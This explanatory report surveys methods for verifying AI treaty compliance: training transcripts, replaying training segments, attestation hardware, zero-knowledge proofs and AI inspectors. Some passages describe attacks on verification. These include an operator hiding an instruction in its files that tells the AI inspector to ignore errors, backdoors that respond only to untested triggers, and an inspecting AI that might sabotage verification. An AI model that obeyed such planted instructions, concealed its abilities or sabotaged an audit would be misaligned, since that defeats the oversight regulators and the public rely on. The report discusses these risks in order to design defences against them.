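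A hash works only for identical files. Operators often compress a model by rounding its weights, which changes the hash completely but leaves the model's behavior almost the same. The regulator could approve each compressed version separately. *IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests a more flexible method. The owner publishes a commitment to the full-precision model, then proves that the probabilities behind each audited answer stay within an allowed distance of that model's. This distance has to be large enough for ordinary compression but small enough to exclude a lightly fine-tuned copy. *IMMACULATE* uses cryptographic proofs, so the weights would not have to enter the auditing environment. Such proofs are still slow. *Sable* (2026), which proves exact results, takes 106 seconds for a 64-layer model and 4,096 tokens.

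## Checking the records of pre-training and post-training

Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so a verifier can re-run a query on the same model and compare the outputs. Training changes the weights at every step, so to check it, the verifier has to establish which weights the model started from, which data it was trained on and how much compute the training used.

### Snapshots and transcripts

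In 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a scheme with four steps.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The copy goes to the operator's storage, and its hash stays on the chip.
2. The operator keeps a training transcript of every run. It contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and saved states, which are copies of the whole model made at regular intervals.
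3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the transcript that leads to those weights. An isolated cluster of computers checks that the transcript is genuine and that the run it describes obeys the rule.

One chip's share of a model consists of millions or billions of numbers, so a false transcript has practically no chance of producing the same numbers by accident. The operator needs a transcript even for a small run, because without one the verifier can't tell whether a snapshot comes from a small run or a large one.

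Inspectors need to examine only a fraction of the chips. In a facility of 100,000 chips, each working at its full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, a 30-day run of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP occupies nearly 1,000 chips, or 1% of the total. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, each chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.94% chance of holding evidence of the run, and inspectors who examine 245 chips a month, or about 3,000 a year, have a 90% chance of finding some. The yearly number falls to about 770 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and rises to 24,300 for one of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the permitted size, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit shows only a model that was still legal.

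Logging is the hardest part to implement. It requires chips that sign their own logs and resist tampering, and many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the hardware for this. The software would also have to find the weights in the chip's memory and recognize when the chip is running a weather model rather than a neural network.

Network taps and memory challenges can provide similar evidence. A tap on the storage network can fingerprint each saved state as the chips write it, and a memory challenge can test which weights a machine is holding. An example rule in Cankaya's system overview would have operators commit every saved state, and the data that led to it, to at least one independent body. But unlike a snapshot, which captures the weights at a moment the operator can't predict, a tap captures only the states the operator chooses to save.

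The verifier also needs to check the starting weights in a transcript. Otherwise, an operator could present a trained model as the random starting point of a new run, or report one long run as several short ones. The 2023 scheme requires the starting weights to come from a publicly known random number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

### Repeating a stretch of training

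Repeating an entire run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier can pick two neighboring saved states and repeat only the steps between them. It loads the first state, feeds in the recorded data in the same order, and compares the result with the second state. The saved states have to include the optimizer's stored values as well as the weights. The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, and it usually keeps running averages from earlier steps.

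The two results will rarely match exactly, because of the same rounding differences as in inference. In training they accumulate, since each step starts from the result of the previous one. In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning*, found almost no error after a single repeated step, with the uncertainty growing in proportion to the number of steps. The verifier can measure the error relative to how far the weights moved:

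error = distance between the two end states / average distance from the starting state to each of them.

If the weights moved a distance of 10 in both runs and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The verifier repeats honest segments several times to measure how large the error normally is, then sets a threshold above that.

Exact reproduction would remove the need for a threshold. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) achieved it across three types of GPU for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and ResNet-50, an image classifier. *Verde* uses its library of reproducible operations for the same purpose, and the companies doing the training only have to store and hash intermediate states. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* presents Verde as a service for customers who pay others to train or run their models.

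When results are exact, two parties who disagree can find the first faulty step by binary search. They compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons isolate one step, which a referee can then repeat. But someone has to repeat the whole run to produce the hashes for comparison. Under a treaty, the search would be more useful after a failed spot check, when seven comparisons would locate the fault in a segment of 100 steps.

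These tests used models far smaller than those an agreement would cover. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists the use of agreed training code and data as one of the claims verification might cover, but its pilot uses DiFR, the inference test described earlier, as the re-running method.

### How many segments to repeat

If a run takes 100,000 steps and the operator saves a state every 100 steps, the run has 1,000 segments, each with 0.1% of its computing. The table shows how many segments the verifier has to repeat to have a good chance of picking at least one bad segment, meaning one in which the declared data and settings do not lead to the recorded result. The percentages give the computing needed as a share of the original run's.

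| Bad segments out of 1,000 | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 (2.9%) | 43 (4.3%) |
| 50 | 57 (5.7%) | 86 (8.6%) |
| 10 | 258 (25.8%) | 368 (36.8%) |
| 1 | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) |

Random checks take little work if the violation affects much of the training, but they are nearly useless if it is confined to one segment. The numbers of checks are lower than the earlier sampling formula gives because the verifier never picks the same segment twice and there are only 1,000 to choose from. The difference is small in the top two rows, but for a single bad segment the formula would give about 3,000 and 4,600 checks.

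Even the least demanding check in the table takes a lot of computing. If the run used 10^26 FLOP, the 29 segments in that check come to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditing cluster of 1,000 chips would need 12 weeks at the useful speed assumed earlier. By comparison, auditing a day of inference took one to seven chips.

Saving states more often reduces the work of checking. With a state every ten steps, there are 10,000 segments, each a tenth as long. If a tenth of them are bad, 29 checks still give a 95% chance of detection, but they now require only 0.3% of the run's compute and take the cluster about eight days. Saving more states requires more storage. For a model with 400 billion weights, at 12 bytes per weight for the weights and the optimizer's averages, each state takes up 4.8 terabytes, and all 10,000 take up 48 petabytes. At the hard-drive price used earlier, that much storage costs under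 €900,000. The operator also loses training time if the chips have to wait while each state is saved.

### Testing every segment cheaply

A verifier that can't repeat every segment of training needs a way to find the suspicious ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents several tests for this.

One test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers the text it has just learned from. For any passage,

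memorization = average loss on text the model never saw − loss on the passage.

A verifier can measure how well a model has memorized a passage by subtracting its loss on the passage from its average loss on unseen text. Lower loss means better prediction, so if the loss is 3.05 on the passage and averages 3.20 on unseen text, memorization is 0.15. Choi and colleagues found that average memorization of a segment of training data peaks in the first state saved after the model trained on that segment, then fades. If the operator made up a saved state or trained on other data, the peak is missing. To check for it, the verifier only has to run the model, and 1% of the data is enough.

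Another test measures how far the weights moved in each segment. An unusually large movement suggests undeclared training or a splice between two runs. Jia and colleagues likewise recommended repeating the largest updates first.

As a third safeguard, the operator hashes the whole dataset and uses the result as the seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing a single bit of the data then produces a completely different order. This makes it very hard to work backward from a finished model to a harmless dataset that would have produced it.

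The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which the researchers trained for 18,000 steps, saving its state every 1,000 steps. They also tested published saved states from three models with up to a billion weights. The next table shows the results for four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
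| Invented states between two real ones | No peak in memorization |
| Less data than declared | Too many passages with low memorization, even when only 5% of the data was missing |
| More data than declared | A large movement of the weights, confirmed by repeating the segment |

The last kind matters most to a verifier looking for forbidden training. The memorization test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared text. Repeating the segment revealed it, even when the extra data made up only 5% of one segment and came from a different source, a collection of computer code. But if a leading model's run covers 40 trillion tokens in 1,000 segments, 5% of a segment is two billion tokens, roughly the length of 20,000 books.

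Together, the new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues call them an opening proposal and do not prove that they are secure. The tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct changes to the weights. Either could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The memorization effect grew stronger in larger models but weakened toward the end of training. The tests also require access to the data, weights and code, so under a treaty they would have to run inside the isolated auditing environment.

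### Fine-tuning

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all the improvement in its models came from post-training. A verifier that checked only pre-training records would have missed that progress.

An undeclared fine-tuning run is easy to hide among other work. The earlier example, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens, takes about 290 chip-hours. The ledger for the 100,000-chip facility left 8.1 million chip-hours unexplained in a month, enough for nearly 28,000 such runs. The resulting model is more useful evidence, since a better count of chip-hours will not solve this problem. If the operator uses it to answer declared requests, re-running a sample of them with the approved model can expose it, although a very light change may fall within the tolerance of a statistical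 test. If the operator uses it only for undeclared work, the inference records contain no trace of it.

Methods exist for checking fine-tuning that the operator has declared. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, which is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. It divides the job into blocks by training step and model layer, so one block might cover 4 layers for 8 steps. During training, the company records the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and a protected area of an ordinary processor recalculates them. The customer learns only whether the results agree.

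The division by layers matters because a protected area has too little memory to hold a whole large model. For a model with 14 billion weights, recording the evidence lengthened training by 11% to 28%, depending on the size of the blocks. With the largest blocks, the evidence took up 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a job with a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. Recalculating one of the largest blocks took two minutes.

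For a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers also calculated how often random checks would pick a block affected by various kinds of cheating.

| Deviation | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
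| Altering 10% of the weights in one step | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

Knowing where a violation would leave traces helps more than checking additional blocks. Checking only the blocks that receive training data gives the customer nearly three times the chance of finding replaced examples, even at half the sampling rate. Rounding causes few problems here, because the weight changes an attacker would need were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors.

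AFTUNE would need changes before it could serve a treaty. Its customer supplies the training data and so knows what they should be, but under a treaty the operator would choose the data. The operator would have to commit to them in advance, and the auditing environment would have to check whether the treaty allowed them. AFTUNE also relies on a protected area inside the operator's own building. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace that area, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) argues that they could work even for the largest runs. Finally, AFTUNE checks only one agreed job, so it provides no evidence about other jobs on the same chips.

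### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts, which it makes in groups, one group for each task. As SemiAnalysis explains, the update depends on how each attempt compares with its group:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group.

If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5. The update makes the first two attempts more likely and the other two less likely. If the operator secretly reverses the scores, the same four texts teach the model the opposite. A record of the texts alone therefore can't show what the model learned. It has to connect five things:

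- the task and the version of the weights that attempted it;
- the attempt, with its random seed and anything that outside tools returned;
- the score and the program or model that gave it;
- the list of attempts that went into each update;
- the weights before and after the update.

The verifier can check most of these links separately. It can re-run a sample of attempts in the same way as other inference. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) offers another tool, a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model that reveals unauthorized changes to the model. The verifier can then re-run the scoring program and repeat the update as it would a segment of pre-training. Tasks that teach a forbidden skill would be visible in the first item, and undeclared training would change the weights in ways that the listed attempts do not explain.

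The verifier has to sample both individual attempts and whole updates. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates with 4,096 attempts each, or about 4.1 million attempts in total. If 1% of the attempts are false, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one by re-running 300 chosen at random. But to repeat a single update, it needs all 4,096 attempts used in that update. Many systems also keep generating attempts while the weights are changing, so one update may use attempts from several versions of the model, and the operator has to keep every version.

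The existing methods for checking training do not cover every stage of it. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning because their safeguard fixes the order of the data before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the data during training. In their variant for data that arrive in batches, the operator commits to each batch before training on it. This might also work for the model's attempts at tasks, but the batches have to be large enough that the operator can't try out different orders until one suits it. AFTUNE also assumes that the dataset exists before training begins. The separate checks could probably be combined, but the combination would need testing against an operator that controls the tasks, the scoring and the updates.

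If generation and updating happen at different sites, the verifier needs records from both. With only the taps at the generating site, the verifier could tell that the model was changing, but not whether the updates followed the rule.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An operator could use it to transfer a forbidden model's abilities to a permitted one. The student might be small, its training might stay far below any compute limit, and its training transcript might be accurate. Because the student did learn from the declared text, every segment that a verifier reran would match the transcript.

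Because the violation lies in where the text came from, the operator would have to name the model that wrote each machine-written dataset and provide the matching inference records. If an approved model wrote the text in the same building, the auditing environment could find the hashes of the model's answers and re-run a sample with that model. For text that arrived from elsewhere, the taps would establish its content and arrival time, but not who wrote it.

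The verifier can check a claim that a particular teacher produced the text by re-running that teacher, but not if the operator says that people wrote the text or names a teacher whose weights the verifier can't obtain. An agreement could forbid training on text without a verified origin, but pre-training uses trillions of tokens whose origin nobody recorded in a verifiable way. The rule would be more practical for post-training, where the datasets are smaller and the operator usually knows who or what produced them. Where the origin remains unknown, the verifier can still test whether the student has gained abilities that its declared training does not explain.

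### Auditing the finished model instead

If the verifier can't check the training, it can insist on examining the finished model before anyone uses it. The operator loads the weights into the auditing environment, where evaluators test the model for forbidden abilities. They may also train it a little further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. If the model passes, its hash goes on the approved-model list, and re-running samples of inference then shows whether the operator is serving that model. This works the same way for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and requires no training transcript.

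An audit can't enforce a cap on training compute, however, because the weights show the model's parameter count but not the number of training tokens.

The tests can also miss things. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that adversarial testing covers only known threat patterns. Choi and colleagues note that a developer can hide a model's abilities from auditors who only ask it questions, and they think knowing the training data would help aim the tests. An auditor who knows that a model was trained on material about software vulnerabilities will test more thoroughly for skills in that area. Without a transcript, the auditor has to guess what to look for, and a backdoor may respond only to a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

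Another weakness is that the operator could use the model privately before the audit, for example to write training data for its successor. It could also copy the weights to another site, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* warns that they could then spread undetected. Taps and guards would have to keep the weights inside the building from the first training step until the model is approved. If the operator never submitted the model, the verifier would again depend on the count of chip-hours.

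## Examining secret models and data without exposing them

Re-running a recorded request can show that the declared model gave the recorded answer, but not whether the answer helped someone build a weapon. A person or program has to read the answer to judge that. They also have to read the training data or practice tasks to check rules about what a model may learn from them. But the material needed for these checks includes the operator's most valuable secrets (the weights, code and data) and its users' private conversations.

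The limits on leaks described earlier protect the weights, but not a secret that fits on one page, such as the idea behind a better training method. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from the equipment that examines the material could matter.

Researchers have proposed four technical solutions, which can be combined.

| Approach | What the parties must trust | What can leak | Cost | Readiness |
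|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure auditing environment | Their own computers, and simple optical parts that both can inspect | The agreed answer, and a little through deliberate faults | Perhaps three racks of computers under constant guard | A design that uses existing parts |
| Hardware that attests to its own work | The chip's maker, or an audit of its design | Whatever the approved program releases, and anything a physical attack extracts | Under 7% of speed on current chips | On sale in a basic form; stronger versions are proposals |
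| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptography and the proving software | The proved statement, and usually the model's structure | Minutes of chip time per proof | Demonstrated for inference, but not for large-scale training |
| AI inspectors | The inspecting model, and the hardware that runs it | Up to two bits per question | 20 to 85 minutes per audit in one test | A prototype |

### The secure auditing environment

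The earlier sections relied on an isolated set of computers that examines the operator's records and releases only an agreed answer. Neither the operator nor the verifier would accept a computer supplied by the other, so Cankaya proposes using at least three: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They sit inside the operator's building, cut off from all other networks.

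1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the records it wants examined, over a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The operator supplies the matching records, and optical splitters give every computer the same copy.
3. Each computer checks the records against the hashes, re-runs the work and applies the agreed test, such as whether the model is on the approved list.
4. The computers compare their verdicts. If all agree, the answer goes to both the operator and the verifier. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

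If the verifier's computer added a stolen secret to the answer, or the operator's computer cleared a forbidden workload, its output would differ from the others'. This works only if the computers don't share a weakness, so they need different hardware, different suppliers and as little common code as possible. The answer also has to be very short, to leave no room for a hidden message. For a record that passes, it could be just the hash the verifier asked about.

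A rigged computer can still leak information by failing deliberately. Cankaya counts one leaked bit for each such failure, and wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. But the timing of a failure can reveal more than one bit. A computer that spoils one audit out of 1,000 can convey about ten bits through which audit it spoils, because log2(1,000) is about 10.

Each side also can't fully secure its own equipment, because chips fast enough to re-run a large model are too complex. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple device direct the work of a fast, untrusted one. The simple device passes on the inputs but withholds the answer that the operator recorded, so a compromised AI chip has to do the calculation and can't just repeat the expected answer. The simple device then compares the chip's result with the recorded answer.

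Nuclear inspectors faced a similar conflict. Radiation measurements can help confirm that an object is a warhead, but they can also reveal its design. Engineers responded with information barriers, devices that take the measurement, analyze it in isolation and show the inspector only the conclusion. Cankaya cites two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and reports only "go" or "no go". TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

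The precedent supports releasing only a verdict, but the task is harder for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. An information barrier also performs one fixed analysis, while an auditing environment must be able to run large models and new software.

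Nobody has yet built the complete environment. Cankaya leaves open how to install the computers, supply them with power and load software securely. The environment could be built in every data center, which would keep all secrets on site but create many places to guard, or in a few shared locations, which would require moving secret data between buildings.

Some of the engineering overlaps with work on protecting models from theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that use one-way links and mathematically checked components to keep out the most capable states, and judges that operators could build them today. It recommends them only for uses such as national security and emergency response, because they allow little connectivity and no software changes, and restrict physical access. The limits on connectivity and access would matter less in an auditing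 room, which has no customers to serve, but fixed software would conflict with Cankaya's plan to update the tests as rules change.

### Hardware that attests to its own work

Recent AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 include a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area mentioned earlier, which even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it is running:

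attestation = signature of (hash of the code, fresh random number).

The verifier supplies the random number so that the operator cannot reuse an old attestation. The chip signs the attestation with a secret key protected by its hardware, and the verifier checks the signature against the maker's public records. If the hash also matches a program that both sides have approved, the verifier knows that a genuine chip is running that program. The program can then examine secret data and release only the agreed answer, with no need for three sets of computers.

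Running models this way slows them only slightly. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models with 7 to 9 billion weights in the protected area of an H100. Signing the attestations added less than 0.2% to the running time. They cite earlier benchmarks in which the protected area itself caused a slowdown of less than 7%. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests extending attestation from single chips to a whole data center, with cameras and access controls that outsiders can also check. Much of the technology exists in separate pieces, but Aarne notes that policymakers can't require it until someone writes precise standards.

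The attestation can be trusted only if the maker's keys stay secret, because a government that obtained them could forge attestations for any program. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Forged attestations and physical attacks both matter under a treaty, because the operator has the chips in its own building and may have its government's help.

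FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a design meant to remove these weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe its two components in *Part II* of a three-part study. A guarantee processor monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against the rules, and a sealed enclosure around both the chip and the processor reveals tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits between the chip and its network, for example in a modified network card. All traffic has to pass through it, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's internal workings. The guarantee processors in many servers could together count the total FLOP of a training run.

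The parties could update the rules only with the approval of a group they had named beforehand. An enclosure that reveals tampering would be enough to check past work. A guarantee about future work needs more, because an operator that no longer cared about being caught could break the seal. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone forces it open.

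The study's rough guess is that operators would accept an extra 1% to 2% on the cost of the hardware in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political support. Time is the larger obstacle. Adding the processor to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. If work had started in April 2025, when the study came out, the process would have ended in 2029 at the earliest, missing the study's target of 2027. Parts that fit existing servers would be faster to deploy but easier to detach. New firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would be faster still, but outside auditors would struggle to check what it does on a proprietary chip.

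Cankaya's objection to network taps also applies to FlexHEG: rival states can't both trust a complex chip, because sabotage is so hard to find. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear verification that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. Commercial chip makers are also unlikely to persuade a foreign state that they could resist their own government.

One reply is to publish the design of the guarantee processor so that anyone can look for backdoors, as Petrie and Aarne propose. This deals with flaws in the design but doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Another reply is that security needn't be perfect against an operator that cheats only in secret. For checking past work, Petrie and Aarne require only that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. This lower standard helps if the operator has to attack enclosures one by one, but not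 if a sabotaged factory puts the same flaw in every chip. The workshop's participants favored combining attestations with measurements from outside the chip, and according to the recap, attestations alone would probably not suffice against a state.

The objection is much weaker within one country. A regulator and a company that both buy from the same chip maker may have no reason to distrust that chip maker. In that case, attestation could help enforce a domestic law years before it could support a treaty between rival countries.

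### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a color-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that otherwise look identical. The inspector hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anyone who sees the colors can say whether the balls were swapped. A bluffer would guess right only half the time, so the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is almost certain that the balls differ but hasn't learned which one is red.

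The same can be done for a calculation. The operator proves that it knows secret numbers w for which

C(x, w) = y,

where C is a public procedure, x a public input and y a public result. For inference, C is the structure of the model, w its weights, x a request and y the answer. A private request can be part of w, with only its hash made public. The verifier needs no computer near the secrets and no trust in anyone's chips, only in the mathematics and in the software that states and checks the proof.

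Producing such a proof takes much more computing time than running the model. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, the pass itself would take about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. Newer systems, such as *Sable*, are faster.

A verifier needs proofs for only a random sample of requests, so zkLLM could be useful even though it is slow. One chip takes 803 seconds per proof, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day.

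| Model size | Chips that produce proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs per day | Share of false records a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights | 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | Above 0.28% |
| 13 billion weights | 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | Above 0.028% |
| 1.3 trillion weights | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10,800 | Above 0.028% |

The last row assumes that a model 100 times larger takes only ten times as long to prove, a pattern zkLLM showed on far smaller models. The calculation also treats every request as a single pass of the length zkLLM tested, but the average request and answer in the usage data cited earlier totaled 6,000 tokens. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice until they improve.

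Proofs of inference still have two technical problems. Most systems require the operator to publish the model's structure, which may be secret. They also replace the chip's rounded decimal arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

Training is much harder to prove. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that proving it would multiply the computing required about 500,000-fold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that estimate for existing systems but dispute that it makes such proofs impractical, arguing that a verifier doesn't need a proof of the whole run. Their design has four steps.

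1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that fixes the model's structure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier picks a step and some random positions in those numbers. The operator re-runs the step on its own chips.
4. A proving program takes the results and proves that they match the earlier hashes and follow from one another by the arithmetic that the chips really use. The numbers stay secret, and so does the model's structure.

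Most of the saving comes from never repeating the training step. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, checking 4,605 random positions has only a 10^−20 probability of missing the error. If only 0.001% are wrong, the same check misses the error about 95% of the time, so a very small change could go undetected.

The proofs could also cap training compute. Each one would include a running total of FLOP and would be impossible to produce once the total passed the declared limit. But the cap would apply only to the declared run, and a developer could use chips to train something else without producing a proof.

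Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of the added cost comes from forcing the chips to calculate in a reproducible order, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on eight chips with a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest runs also divide individual layers among chips, and making that step reproducible currently cuts the bandwidth between them by 64% to 89%.

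They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips, and list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward calculation that training depends on, for a model with even a million parameters. A fundamental obstacle to doing so would force them to redesign the method. The design makes a serious case that the overall problem can be solved, but it hasn't been demonstrated and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which leaves out much of how companies now build leading models.

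Proofs also work best for exact statements. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose letting an operator prove that a classifier flagged less than a set share of the training data. But the classifier would have to be public, which means an operator could test its data beforehand and rewrite whatever the classifier flagged.

Related methods compute directly on encrypted data, so the computer doing the work never has the unencrypted content. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a system that needed about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 600-token answer would take about 50 hours.

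### AI inspectors

Many rules depend on what the records mean, so they can't be checked with a hash or an equation. A human expert could read the records but might remember and repeat them. An AI model can instead read them, return a verdict and then be erased. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capable model could serve as the trusted third party in such cases, provided that it keeps no memory between tasks and its inputs and outputs are strictly limited.

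In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a system for examining secret code. The verifier's AI model splits a broad question into narrow ones. A second model, the inspector, searches and reads the operator's files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The verifier never sees the inspector's reasoning. Before the session starts, the operator must commit to a hash of every file, so it can't change the files in response to the questions.

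To test the system, Rowstron treated the public code of 21 computer science papers as secret. The system had to decide whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. When given the wrong paper, the system correctly answered "no" to both questions in all 21 cases. With the right paper, five of the 42 answers were unexpected, but they seemed correct when Rowstron looked into them. The system also detected that the code for Rowstron's own project lacked a security feature described in a draft of the project's paper.

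It was less reliable on three further questions that required judgment: whether the code was complete, how good it was and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers shouldn't have depended on which paper the system received, yet 18 of 63 changed when the paper did. A second AI tool with full access to the code disputed 11 of the 105 answers from the main test. All 11 were among the 63 answers to these three questions, a dispute rate of about 17%. At that rate, a verifier that sampled 3,000 records a day and asked one similarly vague question about each could expect about 520 disputed answers daily. Both tools used Google's Gemini models, so they may have shared mistakes that the comparison couldn't reveal. A mismatched paper is also an easy case, since a real cheater would make forbidden code resemble the declared code as closely as possible.

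The fixed answers limit what the verifier can learn. With four possible answers, each question reveals at most two bits, and a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80. But four sessions would be enough to extract a 256-bit encryption key, so the limit has to apply across sessions. Even a single bit might help a rival a lot, for example by revealing whether a leading company uses a particular training method, so the operator would need a say in which questions are allowed.

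Without such a limit, protecting the hardware does little good. When Duddu and He let language models in a protected area answer in free text, adversarial questions extracted private information in 49% to 100% of cases. Additional training and a second model that checked and rewrote the answers reduced this to 4% or less. The check took 8.6 seconds, while the answer itself took two or three.

The operator can also attack by hiding instructions in its files, for example by writing a comment telling the inspector to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that the system can't prevent this, because the inspector has to read the files. The system can only preserve the evidence, because the operator has signed hashes of the files that contain the instructions. That may deter a company that fears a lawsuit. Under a treaty, the verifier would need a right to have the evidence re-examined, because in Rowstron's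 design only the operator can unlock the full record. The verifier can also ask the inspector whether the files contain hidden instructions, but an inspector that has been fooled may answer that wrongly too.

Rowstron's prototype only simulated the protected hardware, and the inspector sent what it read to an outside company's model. In a real inspection, the model would have to run inside the auditing environment or on attesting hardware. The two sides would also have to agree on the model. The operator could practice against a model it knew well, while one the verifier supplied in secret might contain hidden behavior. If each computer in the auditing environment ran a different model, their results would often differ in borderline cases, and every difference would look like a fault.

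*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using AI inspectors to screen all the code at organizations likely to do forbidden research. It also warns that outsiders would have to confirm that every required review took place, and that the inspecting AI might try to sabotage the verification. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could be very useful, but only if AI technology develops favorably. For now, an AI inspector's verdict is better used to choose which records to examine more closely than to establish that a breach occurred.

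### Sharing the research instead

All four approaches assume that the operator's secrets should stay secret. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, rejects that assumption for most research. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate the development of the most advanced AI. The plan reads, "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Each side could then object to research that worried it, and the two might agree to ban it.

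*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an arrangement in which, roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or the design of a model. Anyone could also run any experiment that one researcher can run, including fine-tuning. The weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customers' data would remain private.

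Cotra works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and had just spent months assessing the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies. METR had to show in advance that each question was clearly linked to that risk. It couldn't ask open questions, such as how a company trains its models, which might have revealed dangers that nobody had thought of. The companies could also remove information before publication, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss the full evidence. Under Plan A, outside scientists could follow up on anything that looked odd. Rules could be less precise, because researchers at rival companies, who know the subject best and have a strong incentive to complain, would notice when someone violated the spirit of the rules.

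Cotra considers this much better than auditing but "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely, and is especially hopeful about placing assessors inside companies.

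Openness also spreads dangerous methods along with safe ones. Plan A relies on inspectors to keep anyone from exploiting the dangerous ones. That would be harder if leading models need less computing power than the plan assumed, as backslashN argued. States outside the agreement could also read the research.

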